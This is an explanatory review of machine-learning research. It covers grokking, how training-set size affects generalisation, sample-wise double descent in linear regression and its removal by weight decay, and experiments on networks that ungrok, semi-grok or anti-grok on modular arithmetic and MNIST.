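Another measurement fits the MNIST map less well. If more data widen the Goldilocks zone, a network with a larger training set should generalise at a larger norm, before its weights have shrunk as far. In the study that held networks at many different norms, Truong and colleagues also trained some without fixing the norm, on addition mod 59 with between 30% and 65% of the pairs. More data didn't let these networks generalise at a noticeably larger norm. They generalised at 56.4 with the smallest training set and 55.7 with the largest, and never below 54.8.

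The toy model of addition is consistent with this result. All its successful runs end at the same point, E, and extra examples change only the slope of the path to it. Omnigrok thus gives two accounts of how more data shorten the delay. In the MNIST map, the weights have less far to shrink, while in the toy model the network reaches the same point sooner. The measurements on modular addition favour the toy model's account.

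Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay without using weight norm. They treat training as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed generalisation by training small transformers on modular division, and memorisation by training them on the same amount of data with random answers, so that there was no rule to learn. A delay should appear when a network can memorise the data faster than it can learn the rule. Larger networks memorise faster, so they are more likely to show a delay. Adding data makes a delay less likely because a larger dataset takes longer to memorise.

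They fitted formulas to both times for ten values of p between 97 and 139, always training on half of the table. The formulas implied that above p ≈ 168, no size of network would show a delay in every run. In the experiments, the range of network sizes with a consistent delay did narrow as p grew, and at p = 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. The cut-off was approximate, since they found five cases of consistent delay between 173 and 191. Changing p changes the task as well as the amount of data. Between p = 97 and p = 199, the training set grows from 4,656 pairs to 19,701, and the number of possible answers doubles.

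### Which examples, and how many updates

Grokking can occur even with a large training set if some kinds of example are rare. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) created artificial data with four classes, each made up of two subclasses. When they sampled the subclasses evenly, grokking weakened as the training set grew. When they kept only 1% or 5% of the usual share of some subclasses, grokking reappeared with training sets of 4,000 and 5,000 examples. By their sampling formula, a set of 5,000 with one subclass per class cut to 1% contains only 13 examples of each rare subclass and 1,237 of each common one.

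When Carvalho and colleagues removed these subclasses completely, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. They conclude that a mismatch between training and test data causes grokking, rather than the small number of examples. However, their experiments don't isolate the effect of the mismatch, because all of them used starting weights multiplied by 8. The experiments do show that extra examples shorten the delay only if those examples cover what the network has yet to learn.

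A larger training set can also slow learning, measured in training steps. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to fill in the score tables that biologists use to align two DNA sequences. The transformers reached 98% accuracy on new tables in the fewest steps with a medium-sized training set. With larger sets, they took longer both to fit the training tables and to generalise, but the two happened close together, so the grokking delay stayed short. On three-digit multiplication, learning speed levelled off with larger sets but did not fall.

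Part of the reason is that the experimenters counted training in steps of 160 examples, and each step covers a smaller share of a larger training set. Measured in passes through the data, larger sets still needed less training. Chance patterns in the data may also contribute. In a separate task with a simple rule for updating rows of zeros and ones, small samples contained such patterns, which helped the network start learning but faded as the sample grew. When So and colleagues deliberately added similar patterns to the training data, networks learned the rule in fewer steps. They have not yet measured these patterns in the alignment tables.

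They say explicitly that the slowdown does not mean lower final accuracy. In most of the experiments on data size, networks generalised sooner with more examples, until the effect levelled off. None of the experiments showed a larger training set undoing generalisation that a network had already achieved. Extra data can raise test error in other settings, as in sample-wise double descent.

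## Can more training data ever lower test accuracy?

More training data can lower test accuracy, but only in a narrow range of training set sizes, close to the largest set the model can fit exactly. It can happen there when the training answers are noisy or the model cannot fully represent the rule behind them. Outside that range, more data normally helps.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to at least 1989, before modern deep learning, and notes that linear models also show it. The cause is easiest to see in linear regression, because its test error has a simple formula.

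### Fitting noisy answers exactly

In the linear regression that Nakkiran analysed, each example has d inputs drawn at random from a standard bell curve. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, with true weights β, plus random noise of typical size σ. The model learns its own d weights from n examples. Its excess test error is its average squared error on new examples minus σ², the unavoidable error from noise. This excess equals the squared distance between the learned and true weights.

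When n is less than d, infinitely many sets of weights fit every training answer exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the set with the smallest norm if it starts from zero. When n equals d, only one exact fit exists. When n is greater than d, there is usually no exact fit, and training finds the weights with the smallest total squared error.

A model with two weights shows why the exact fit goes wrong. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 0, so the right answer is always the first input. The first training example has inputs (1, 0) and the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 1 and 0, which are correct. The second example has inputs (1, 0.1) and the answer 1.1, which is too high by 0.1. Fitting both examples requires a second weight of 1, because 0.1 times that weight has to supply the extra 0.1. The error of 0.1 in the answer therefore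 causes an error of 1 in the weight. Adding a third example, with inputs (0, 1) and the answer 0, makes an exact fit impossible. The best compromise is then about 1.05 and 0.005, which is close to the true weights again.

The same thing happens with many weights. As Nakkiran explains, when n is just below d, a new example's inputs are almost entirely a combination of earlier inputs, with only a small component in a new direction. The model has to use that small component to fit the noise in the new answer, which takes large weights. With d = 1,000 and n = 990, only about 1% of a new example's squared length lies in a new direction.

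For n below d, the result is

excess test error ≈ (1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n)

The first term comes from the part of the true weights that the examples do not determine, and it falls steadily as n grows. The second term comes from fitting the noise, and it grows without limit as n approaches d. Once n exceeds d, the first term disappears and the error is about σ²d/(n − d), which falls with every new example.

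The squared norm of the learned weights contains the same noise term. Below d it is about (n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n), so the noise adds as much to the squared norm as it adds to the test error. With d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the formulas give:

| Training examples (n) | Error from unrevealed weights | Error from fitted noise | Excess test error | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
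| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Going from 900 to 990 training examples makes the error five times larger. At 990 examples, the regression is no better than a model that always predicts zero, which would also have an excess error of 1. Nakkiran's simulations, averaged over 50 trials, agree closely with the formulas.

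The harmful range is narrow. The error starts to rise at n = d(1 − σ/‖β‖), which is 900 here, and returns to its n = 900 value by about 1,053 examples. With σ = 0.01, the rise would start at n = 990. With no noise, the excess error is (1 − n/d)‖β‖² and never rises.

A mismatch between model and task can act like noise. Suppose the recorded answers are perfect but depend partly on inputs that the model does not receive. That part of each answer is then effectively random for the model. If the missing inputs account for 1% of ‖β‖² = 1, they have the same effect as noise with σ = 0.1.

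These results concern squared error. The closest theoretical result for accuracy is in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* by Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020). They derived the error rate of linear models that sort examples into two classes, and found that at some model sizes it rises as the training set grows. They also found that the point at which a model can only just fit its data depends on the loss. This happens when there are as many examples as weights with squared error, but more than twice as many examples as weights with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, because the model then only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, not produce an exact value.

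### Evidence from deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it can reach close to zero training error. This limit depends on the network, the data and the length of training, so the number of weights in a deep network does not determine it. They hypothesise that more data can lower test accuracy only when the number of examples is close to this limit. They call the hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to specify how close it must be.

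In their experiments, more data generally lowers test error, but it also moves the peak in test error towards larger models. A network that was easily large enough to fit the smaller training set may be barely large enough to fit the larger one, and its test error can then rise.

Their clearest case is translation from German to English. They trained six-layer transformers of many sizes on either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences, without adding noise to the data. For some sizes, training on 18,000 sentences gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. The experiment measured perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, so it doesn't establish that the transformer got more words wrong. Overconfidence could account for some of the rise, as with the U-shaped test loss of other networks.

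Nakkiran and colleagues did measure the percentage of wrong answers for image classifiers, but found a weaker effect. They trained five-layer convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced 10% or 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. For some intermediate network sizes, training on four times as many examples did not lower the test error, but did not clearly raise it either. Smaller and larger networks improved with more data.

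A simpler network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, did show a real peak in test error as the amount of training data grew. Its first layer had fixed random weights, so training the second layer amounted to linear regression. The rise in error with more data is thus well established for linear models and for networks that behave like them. For fully trained deep networks, the only direct evidence is one set of translation experiments and a plateau in test error.

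OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the research on the company's website, reports that the peak is smaller and easy to miss without added wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the network and the data. They imagine replacing the random wrong labels with labels that follow a hidden rule but look random to the network. A perfect classifier could then get every label right, but the network would perform exactly as it does with random ones.

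Later studies have found the effect in some settings and not in others. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024) report sample-wise double descent in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Their training data were extremely noisy, and in one experiment 90% of the examples contained noise about 30 times as powerful as the signal. When they varied the size of the network, the peak was absent if no more than 20% of the examples were noisy. They also proved that linear autoencoders have no such peak, provided there are enough training examples.

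On MNIST, *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) compares networks with one hidden layer trained on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images. Test error fell as the networks grew wider, and larger training sets gave lower error overall. A narrow peak in test error could fall between these widely spaced sizes, but the result agrees with Omnigrok's map of the same data. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) concludes that a peak is not universal in deep learning. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the peak as rigorously understood in linear and related models but more complex in deep networks.

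### How weight decay removes the peak

Near n = d, the regression uses large weights to reproduce small errors, so penalising large weights should help. Ridge regression adds λ times the squared weight norm to the training error, which has the same effect as weight decay. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2021) proved that with the best λ, the average test error of the linear model described above never rises as examples are added. The best λ is dσ²/‖β‖² for any number of examples, which is 10 for the figures in the table.

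The penalty greatly reduces the effect of noise in directions that the training examples barely cover, and hardly changes it in well-covered directions. Let s measure how strongly the training examples vary along a given direction in input space. An exact fit multiplies the noise in that direction by 1/s, and ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + λ). With λ = 10, the factor drops from 10 to about 0.01 in a barely covered direction (s = 0.1), but only from 0.0333 to 0.0330 in a well-covered one (s = 30).

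The proof works because a new example can increase the values of s but never reduce them, and with the best penalty, each direction contributes σ²/(s² + λ) to the error, which can only fall as s grows. Without a penalty, a direction whose s goes from zero to slightly above zero suddenly contributes a lot of noise.

At 990 examples, the best penalty lowers the excess error from 1.00 to about 0.10. With the same penalty, the excess error is roughly 0.51 at 500 examples, 0.15 at 900 and 0.06 at 1,100, so the peak disappears. A stronger penalty also prevents the error from rising as examples are added, but gives a higher error at each training set size.

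The guarantee depends on the data. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a case with two inputs in which more data can increase the error even with the best penalty. In 98% of examples only the first input is active, and the answer is always 1. In the other 2% only the second is active, and the answer is +20 or −20 at random. The first weight needs almost no penalty and the second needs a very strong one, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both. Adding a second training example raises the excess error from about 0.157 to 0.179.

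Evidence for the remedy in deep networks is indirect, because the main experiment varied network size rather than the amount of data. The researchers trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, without adding label noise. With little or no weight decay, test error rose and fell as the networks grew. With the best λ for each size, it mostly fell, but no single λ was best for every size. Choosing λ well seems essential, since the earlier *Deep Double Descent* experiments include a case with 20% label noise where the peak persisted despite weight decay. The closest test of training set size used a network with a fixed random first layer on Fashion-MNIST, and tuning λ removed the rise in test error.

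Stopping training early can help too. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues saw no case of more data hurting performance when they stopped training at the lowest test error, though they know of nothing that rules it out. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that such measures may be why double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with scale.

Averaging over many networks is another way to avoid relying on one bad fit. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with random labels for either 20% or all of the training images. As width varied, individual networks showed a clear peak in test loss. The peak disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many networks, sampled by a method that favours small weights. With all labels random, the test loss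 at one width near the peak was 8.66 for single networks and 2.30 for the average, which is the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability. Random labels contain nothing that generalises to the test set, so the whole difference came from the single networks' overconfident predictions.

### Test error plotted against weight norm

Since noise raises the test error and the squared norm by the same amount, one might expect the norm to predict the error. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, worked out the exact relationship for linear models. With N for the squared weight norm and no penalty, their result for n below d is

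excess test error = √((N − ‖β‖² + σ²)² + 4‖β‖²σ²) − σ²

This curve falls to a minimum at N = ‖β‖² − σ² and then rises. For the figures in the table, the minimum is at a squared norm of 0.99, which the model reaches at 900 examples. Until that point, the norm grows mainly because the model is learning the true weights, and after it mainly because the model is fitting noise.

The curve resembles the U-shaped test loss in Omnigrok, but Omnigrok varies the weight norm directly on a fixed training set, whereas here the norm changes because the number of training examples changes. The rescaling objection also doesn't apply, because doubling the weights of a linear regression doubles its predictions.

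Even in this simple model, the norm doesn't determine the error. The squared norm is 1.10 at both about 941 and 1,100 examples, but the error is 0.22 with the smaller training set and 0.10 with the larger. Above d, the excess error is N − ‖β‖². With the best penalty, it is ‖β‖² − N, so it falls linearly as N rises. As the training set grows from 500 to 1,100 examples, the squared norm rises from about 0.49 to 0.94 while the error falls from 0.51 to 0.06. A larger norm goes with better generalisation here because the penalty keeps most of the noise out of the weights.

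Wang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in regression on random features, using 100 training examples and varying the number of features. Two models of different sizes could have the same norm, but the one with more features than examples had the lower test error. Among models with more features than examples, error rose almost in proportion to the squared norm. They explicitly avoid claiming that the norm is the best measure of a model's capacity.

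*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) relates the test performance of deep networks during training to a more elaborate measure based on the norms of their layers. The relationship followed regular laws in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on MNIST and CIFAR images. Some form of norm is therefore a useful guide to ordinary learning, but this result does not show whether the norm causes a peak.

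### How this differs from losing generalisation

The grokking experiments on modular arithmetic lack both conditions that make extra data harmful, because every training answer is correct and a small transformer can represent the rule exactly. As expected, larger training sets in those experiments shortened the delay before generalisation and did not lower the final accuracy.

Each of the translation transformers started from scratch, as in Nakkiran's regression, so none of them lost an ability. *Deep Double Descent* also includes single networks whose test error fell, rose and fell again as they trained on data with some wrong labels. However, their training sets stayed the same, and the rise came around the point where they were beginning to fit all the labels.

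In linear regression, giving a trained model more data could make it worse. If a model trained on 900 examples received 90 more and continued training without a penalty, gradient descent would take it to the same weights as a model trained on all 990 from the start, and its excess error would rise from 0.19 to 1.00. None of the experiments described here tested this on a neural network that had already generalised.

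## What happens when a generalising network is retrained on less data?

A network that generalises can ungrok, or go back to memorising, when it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues predicted this from a theory about how much weight norm memorising and generalising each require, and then observed it.

### Two circuits in one network

The theory concerns circuits, internal mechanisms that turn an input into logits. A transformer learning modular addition can develop a memorising circuit, which gives the right answer only for the training pairs, and a generalising circuit, which applies the rule and so works for every pair. The theory treats the network's logits as the sum of the two circuits' logits.

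Even after the network gets every training answer right, the training data keep driving the weights up while weight decay shrinks them. The outcome depends on circuit efficiency, which is the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Suppose one circuit needs a norm of 20 to give the right answer a logit of 10, and another needs a norm of 30 to do the same. Both fit the training data equally well, but weight decay penalises the squared norm, which is 400 for the first circuit and 900 for the second. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the first circuit and weakening the second.

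In this theory, a network groks if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but develops more slowly. The network memorises first, and its weight norm then gradually shifts from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

### Why a critical data size exists

A rule that correctly adds 1,000 pairs also works for the next pair, so the generalising circuit does not have to change when the training set grows. A memorising circuit almost certainly gets the new pair wrong, so it has to store another answer. Keeping the logits the same size then requires a larger weight norm.

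With only a handful of examples, memorising should incur a smaller weight decay penalty than following a general rule. The penalty for memorising rises with each example while the penalty for the rule stays constant, so the two are equal at some training set size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical data size. Training should end in memorisation well below this size and in generalisation well above it. The strength of weight decay, λ, should not affect the critical data size, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

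Some tasks may have no crossover. A modular arithmetic table has a limited number of entries, and memorising all of them could still require a smaller weight norm than following the rule. This is one possible reason why the networks that Power and colleagues trained on a cubic polynomial only memorised their training examples.

### A model with two adjustable strengths

To check that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues built a model from two fixed lookup tables. The rule table has the right answer for every example, while the memorised table has right answers for the training examples and wrong answers for the test examples. Training adjusts only the tables' strengths, w_G for the rule table and w_M for the memorised table. On a training example, the right answer gets a logit of w_G + w_M. On a test example, the right answer gets w_G and a wrong answer gets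 w_M, so the model fails every test example until w_G exceeds w_M.

The weight norm of the model follows the formula

squared norm = P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ)

Here P_G and P_M are the norms at which the tables produce a logit of 1, and κ describes how quickly logits grow with the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, κ would be the number of layers. The main simulation used κ = 1.2, with P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, which makes the rule more efficient.

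Each table's strength was defined as the product of two numbers to control the speed of learning. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. One number started at zero for both tables. The other started at 1 for the memorised table and 0.005 for the rule table, so the rule table's strength grew more slowly at first.

The model memorised quickly. Its rule table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorised table, and the test loss fell along with the total norm. Raising P_G to 4 made the rule less efficient than memorising, and the test loss never fell. When both tables started with the same factors, the test loss fell with the training loss, without a delay.

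For κ below 2, the strengths that minimise the total loss satisfy

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

With the values above, the rule table ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorised one. The formula does not contain λ, so weight decay should affect the speed of the transition but not its outcome.

For κ of 2 or more, the more efficient circuit produces the entire logit. Suppose two circuits are equally efficient, with P = 1, and must together produce a logit of 10. With κ = 1, a single circuit has a squared norm of 100, while two circuits producing 5 each have a total of 50, so weight decay favours sharing. With κ = 4, it favours a single circuit, whose squared norm is about 3.2, compared with a total of about 4.5 for two. The theory therefore allows either a mixture of circuits or a complete switch near the critical dataset size, depending on κ.

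The model does not predict actual numbers well. In an online discussion of the paper, Varma and colleagues say they had expected the norms and logits of real circuits to follow a power law like this one, but nearly all their measurements seemed to contradict it. The model also assumes that the rule develops slowly, but does not explain why. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma suggested that a network can memorise one answer at a time, each useful by itself, whereas a rule needs several parts that only work together.

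Varma said in the same interview that the memorising and generalising circuits in their transformers, unlike the two tables, share many weights, far more than chance would produce. Other networks show a cleaner division. Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks to decide whether a few relevant bits in a longer string contain an odd number of ones. A small group of neurons grew rapidly and took over from a dense network that generalised badly. *To Grok or Not to Grok* reports networks that memorised wrong answers in their training set and still generalised perfectly to correct ones. Removing the memorising neurons made the networks reproduce fewer of the wrong answers and get more of the other examples right. So memorising and generalising can coexist in one network, as the theory requires, whether or not they use separate weights.

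### Measuring the cost of each circuit

Varma and colleagues tested the claim about efficiency by training networks that contained only one kind of circuit. To get memorising networks, they trained on addition mod 113 with the answers replaced by random ones, which leaves no rule to learn. To get generalising networks, they trained on large parts of the real addition table and kept the networks in which the known rotation algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the logits' overall size. They varied λ, the random seed and the number of training pairs, and recorded the norm and the logit of the right answer at the end of each run.

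As predicted, memorising networks with more pairs to store needed a larger norm to reach the same logit, while the norm of generalising networks did not depend on the number of pairs. The results varied widely between random seeds. Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits can implement the same algorithm, some more efficiently than others, and that the starting weights determine which one a network learns. The rotation algorithm, for example, can use different sets of frequencies.

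When Arize AI asked how Varma and colleagues had estimated the critical size, Rohin Shah replied that generalising networks usually had weight norms between 27 and 33, and that memorising networks reached the same norms with 500 to 1,000 training pairs. That puts the critical size at 4–8% of the pairs in the table.

### Retraining on a subset

In their ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues first trained a one-layer transformer on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training it on a random subset and tested it on other pairs. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten random seeds for each. With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to a very low level while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With intermediate subsets, test accuracy settled between those two levels.

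The first stage used the whole table, so the network had already seen the pairs on which it was later tested, and its initial 100% accuracy does not by itself prove that it had generalised. Better evidence comes from the separate finding that networks trained on large parts of the table rely almost entirely on the rotation algorithm. On that evidence, the network lost a working rule, not just stored answers.

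Longer training alone does not explain the loss. In the online discussion, Varma and colleagues say that their grokked networks did not ungrok on unchanged data, although training often ran for much longer than grokking had taken. Other researchers have seen test accuracy collapse on unchanged data, but in networks trained without weight decay.

The drop came at almost exactly the same subset size for every λ they tried. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks involving modular arithmetic or rearranging objects, retraining for 100,000 steps each time. Test accuracy often fell to nearly zero, and in most of the tasks λ again made no difference to the subset size at which the drop occurred.

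This independence applies to networks that have stopped changing. Varma told AXRP that he was fairly sure ungrokking takes longer with weaker weight decay, though the paper does not show it. λ can therefore appear to determine whether a network generalises at all when an experiment has a time limit. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates that transformers trained from scratch on modular addition need λ above roughly 0.016 to generalise within a fixed training time. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* says that low λ suppresses generalisation however long training lasts, but its runs cannot establish this because they stopped at 150,000 steps.

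Accuracy dropped sharply, but the network changed more gradually. As the subset shrank, the ratio of the rule's logits to the memorisation logits fell steadily, over about six orders of magnitude. The two-table model shows how a gradual change can make accuracy drop suddenly. The rule table is 1.33 times as strong as the memorisation table if memorising needs 10% more norm than the rule, but only 0.73 times as strong if it needs 10% less. That is enough to turn every test answer from right to wrong. Real accuracy changes less abruptly because the circuits' confidence varies between pairs.

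The theory also implies that ungrokking does not require large weights. On a small subset, memorising produces the same logits as the rule with a smaller weight norm, so a network could stop generalising while its norm falls. In Omnigrok's account of grokking, by contrast, a falling norm leads a memorising network to generalise.

No other team appears to have published a repetition of the retraining experiment. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report "ungrokking" in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, but they use the word for networks that start from random weights, memorise a small training set and never generalise. Their results support the existence of a critical dataset size, but they did not test whether a network that has generalised can lose the ability.

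### Networks that stop halfway

Near the critical size, the theory allows a network to end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call a delayed rise to middling accuracy semi-grokking. It was hard to find because networks generalise extremely slowly near the crossover and small changes in the mixture greatly affect accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore used training sets somewhat larger than their estimate of the critical size and relied on random variation to make the two circuits equally efficient in a few runs.

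Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended in semi-grokking, one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising completely. For example, one network trained on 1,532 pairs rose to about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its test accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers think the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule.

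Varma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the six networks might also have generalised fully with more time. The experiment shows that accuracy can plateau at a middling level for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that it can stay there permanently. The paper also describes brief spikes in test accuracy during semi-grokking. Shah later attributed the spikes to a probable bug in the plotting code.

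Huang and colleagues independently found semi-grokking in smaller transformers. Networks with a hidden width of 64 reached middling accuracy with between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs. These accuracies are averages over 11 random seeds, so they could partly reflect some networks generalising fully and others not at all. However, they also show an example, with a width of 32 and 3,000 pairs, in which test accuracy passes through several plateaus.

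### Why estimates of the critical size differ

Researchers have published very different critical sizes for addition mod 113. Liu et al. and Varma et al. used transformers with the same dimensions and learning rate, so network design does not explain the gap between their figures.

| Source | How the network was trained | What marks the critical size | Training pairs | Share of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
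| Varma and colleagues | Separate memorising and generalising networks | Equal norms | 500–1,000 | 4–8% |
| Varma and colleagues | On the full table, then on a subset | About 70% test accuracy | 800–1,000 | 6–8% |
| Varma and colleagues | From scratch | About 70% test accuracy | About 2,000 | 16% |
| Huang and colleagues | From scratch, width 64 | Nearly perfect test accuracy | About 3,000 | 23% |
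| Liu and colleagues | From scratch, at a fixed weight norm | Lowest share at which test loss becomes low | About 3,200 | 25% |

The main difference is probably that a retrained network already has the generalising circuit and will keep it if weight decay favours it, while a network that starts from random weights has to find the circuit before the experiment stops. Varma and colleagues found that, on the smaller training sets, networks that started with the generalising circuit always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the latter had not found the best available solution.

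A theorem by Mohamadi, Li and colleagues suggests why the rule is hard to find. Early in training, a network still relies on its random starting features. They prove that in this phase, a network that treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols cannot do well on modular addition unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all pairs. After this phase, which a retrained network has already passed, a simple network with weights of limited size can generalise from substantially fewer pairs.

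Liu and colleagues also held the weight norm fixed, which prevents the gradual shift to smaller weights that the theory of circuit efficiency relies on. They looked for low test loss, a stricter standard than 70% accuracy. Varma and colleagues themselves say the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

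Network size also matters. Huang and colleagues needed about 4,000 pairs for nearly perfect accuracy at a width of 32, compared with 3,000 at a width of 64. Zhu and colleagues instead found that wider networks needed more data on IMDb reviews, but they had enlarged the starting weights. A network with a width of 8 could not memorise 3,000 pairs, but it sometimes began to generalise while its training accuracy was still rising. Its weight norm increased as it did so, whereas the norm fell in the grokking runs.

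### Help from a network that has already grokked

If the obstacle is finding the rule, a network might generalise from less data when another network guides it. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) tested this in *When Data Falls Short* using knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained "teacher". The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition or subtraction mod 113 from 35% of the table. The student started from random weights and had to learn the same operation mod 107.

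With 20% of the table, about 2,290 pairs, an unaided network had not generalised after 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. The student generalised quickly in both cases, although weight decay improved its final accuracy. Singh and colleagues copied the teacher's output at the position of the plus or minus sign, before the network reads the modulus, so that the student would learn about the operation in general, not the number 113.

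They take 25% as the critical size and say that generalisation below it is impossible without help, but other experiments contradict this. Zhu and colleagues saw a transformer generalise from 16% of the table for p = 113, and Varma and colleagues trained a network that did so from 12%, after 18 million epochs. The student's 20% is also well above the 4–8% at which memorising becomes more efficient. Distillation evidently made the rule much easier to find, but the experiment does not show that a network can generalise where memorising is more efficient. The student also did not learn from 20% of one table alone, because its teacher had learned from another table.

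The student's weight norm rose throughout, which Singh and colleagues present as evidence against explanations that require a falling norm. Their result shows that a network can generalise without shrinking its weights when a teacher supplies part of the solution. It is weaker evidence about unaided networks, which in their tests with 30% of the table generalised within 15,000 iterations only with weight decay.

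### Ungrokking and catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, Singh and colleagues took a transformer that had grokked arithmetic mod 113 and continued training it on the same operation mod 107. It learned the new task quickly, but its accuracy on the old one collapsed. When training also rewarded it for matching its original outputs, it kept nearly perfect accuracy on the old task while learning the new one.

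Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case of forgetting with more specific predictions. Their theory predicts that the retrained network will lose generalisation even though it receives no new examples or conflicting answers and the old rule still gets every remaining example right. It also predicts a sharp threshold that does not depend on λ. Varma confirmed to AXRP that the theory does not predict the threshold's exact position.

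The experiment also helps to distinguish between explanations of grokking. If a network groks simply because it has finally found a good representation of the numbers, removing some examples should not make it lose that representation. If it reaches the rule by moving at random among solutions that fit the training data, it might lose the rule again, but this should also happen when the data is unchanged. An explanation of ungrokking therefore has to include something that makes training favour memorising once the training set is small.

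Something other than weight norm may decide which solution the network learns. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen and Estan-Ruiz, 2026) also describes grokking as a transition between competing solutions, but ranks them by how freely the weights can change around each one without raising the loss. In this theory, the network moves to the generalising solution because the weights have more freedom there. The retraining experiments support the idea that solutions compete and that the outcome depends on the amount of data, while the link to weight norm comes from the separate measurements of norms and logits.

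### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their theory is its reliance on weight decay. Networks can grok without it, as the original experiments showed, although usually more slowly. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends to favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why weaker weight decay lengthens the delay without making it infinite, but they did not measure such a tendency.

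If something other than weight decay also favours efficient circuits, a network that grokked without weight decay should ungrok when it continues training on a small enough subset of its data. Varma agreed with this prediction in the AXRP interview, but said that the amount of data might not be the right quantity to vary for every kind of efficiency. The published retraining experiments all used weight decay.

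## Can a network stop generalising if training simply continues?

A network can lose part of its ability to generalise even if it keeps training on the same examples. In Prakash and Martin's clearest case of anti-grokking, a network trained without weight decay reached its best test accuracy after about a million steps and had lost much of that accuracy by ten million. The cause is uncertain, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiment.

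### Ten million steps on MNIST

Prakash and Martin started from Omnigrok's setup for grokking on digit images. They trained a three-layer ReLU network, with 200 units in each hidden layer, on 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. They multiplied the standard starting weights and biases by 8, set λ to 0 and used squared error as the loss. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005. Each step used 200 images, so ten million steps took the network through its training set two million times.

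Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy then climbed rapidly and peaked at about a million steps. By the end of the run, test accuracy had dropped to about 50%, although the network still classified every training image correctly. The weight norm grew throughout, both while test accuracy rose and while it fell.

With weight decay of λ = 0.01 and everything else the same, test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then stayed close to it for a long time. The decay was weak, removing five millionths of every weight at each step. Alone, it would halve a weight in about 139,000 steps, which is still fast compared with a run of ten million steps, and the weight norm did not keep growing.

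Prakash and Martin also tried a smaller starting scale, α = 4. Test accuracy averaged 89% between 50,000 and 500,000 steps and 62% after that, so the fall doesn't depend on one particular scale. It is less clear how much the fall depends on chance, because the paper's settings for the MNIST network include a single random seed, while a table caption mentions "various seeds" without giving a number.

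### A smaller fall in modular addition

The second network was a one-layer transformer for addition mod 113, modelled on the one Nanda and colleagues had studied. Its test accuracy averaged 40% before it generalised, 97% around the peak and 68% afterwards, while training accuracy was 100% in all three periods. In a closer analysis of the network at each stage, test accuracy after the peak was 60%.

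The abstract describes this result too as a return to chance, which is below 1% for addition mod 113.

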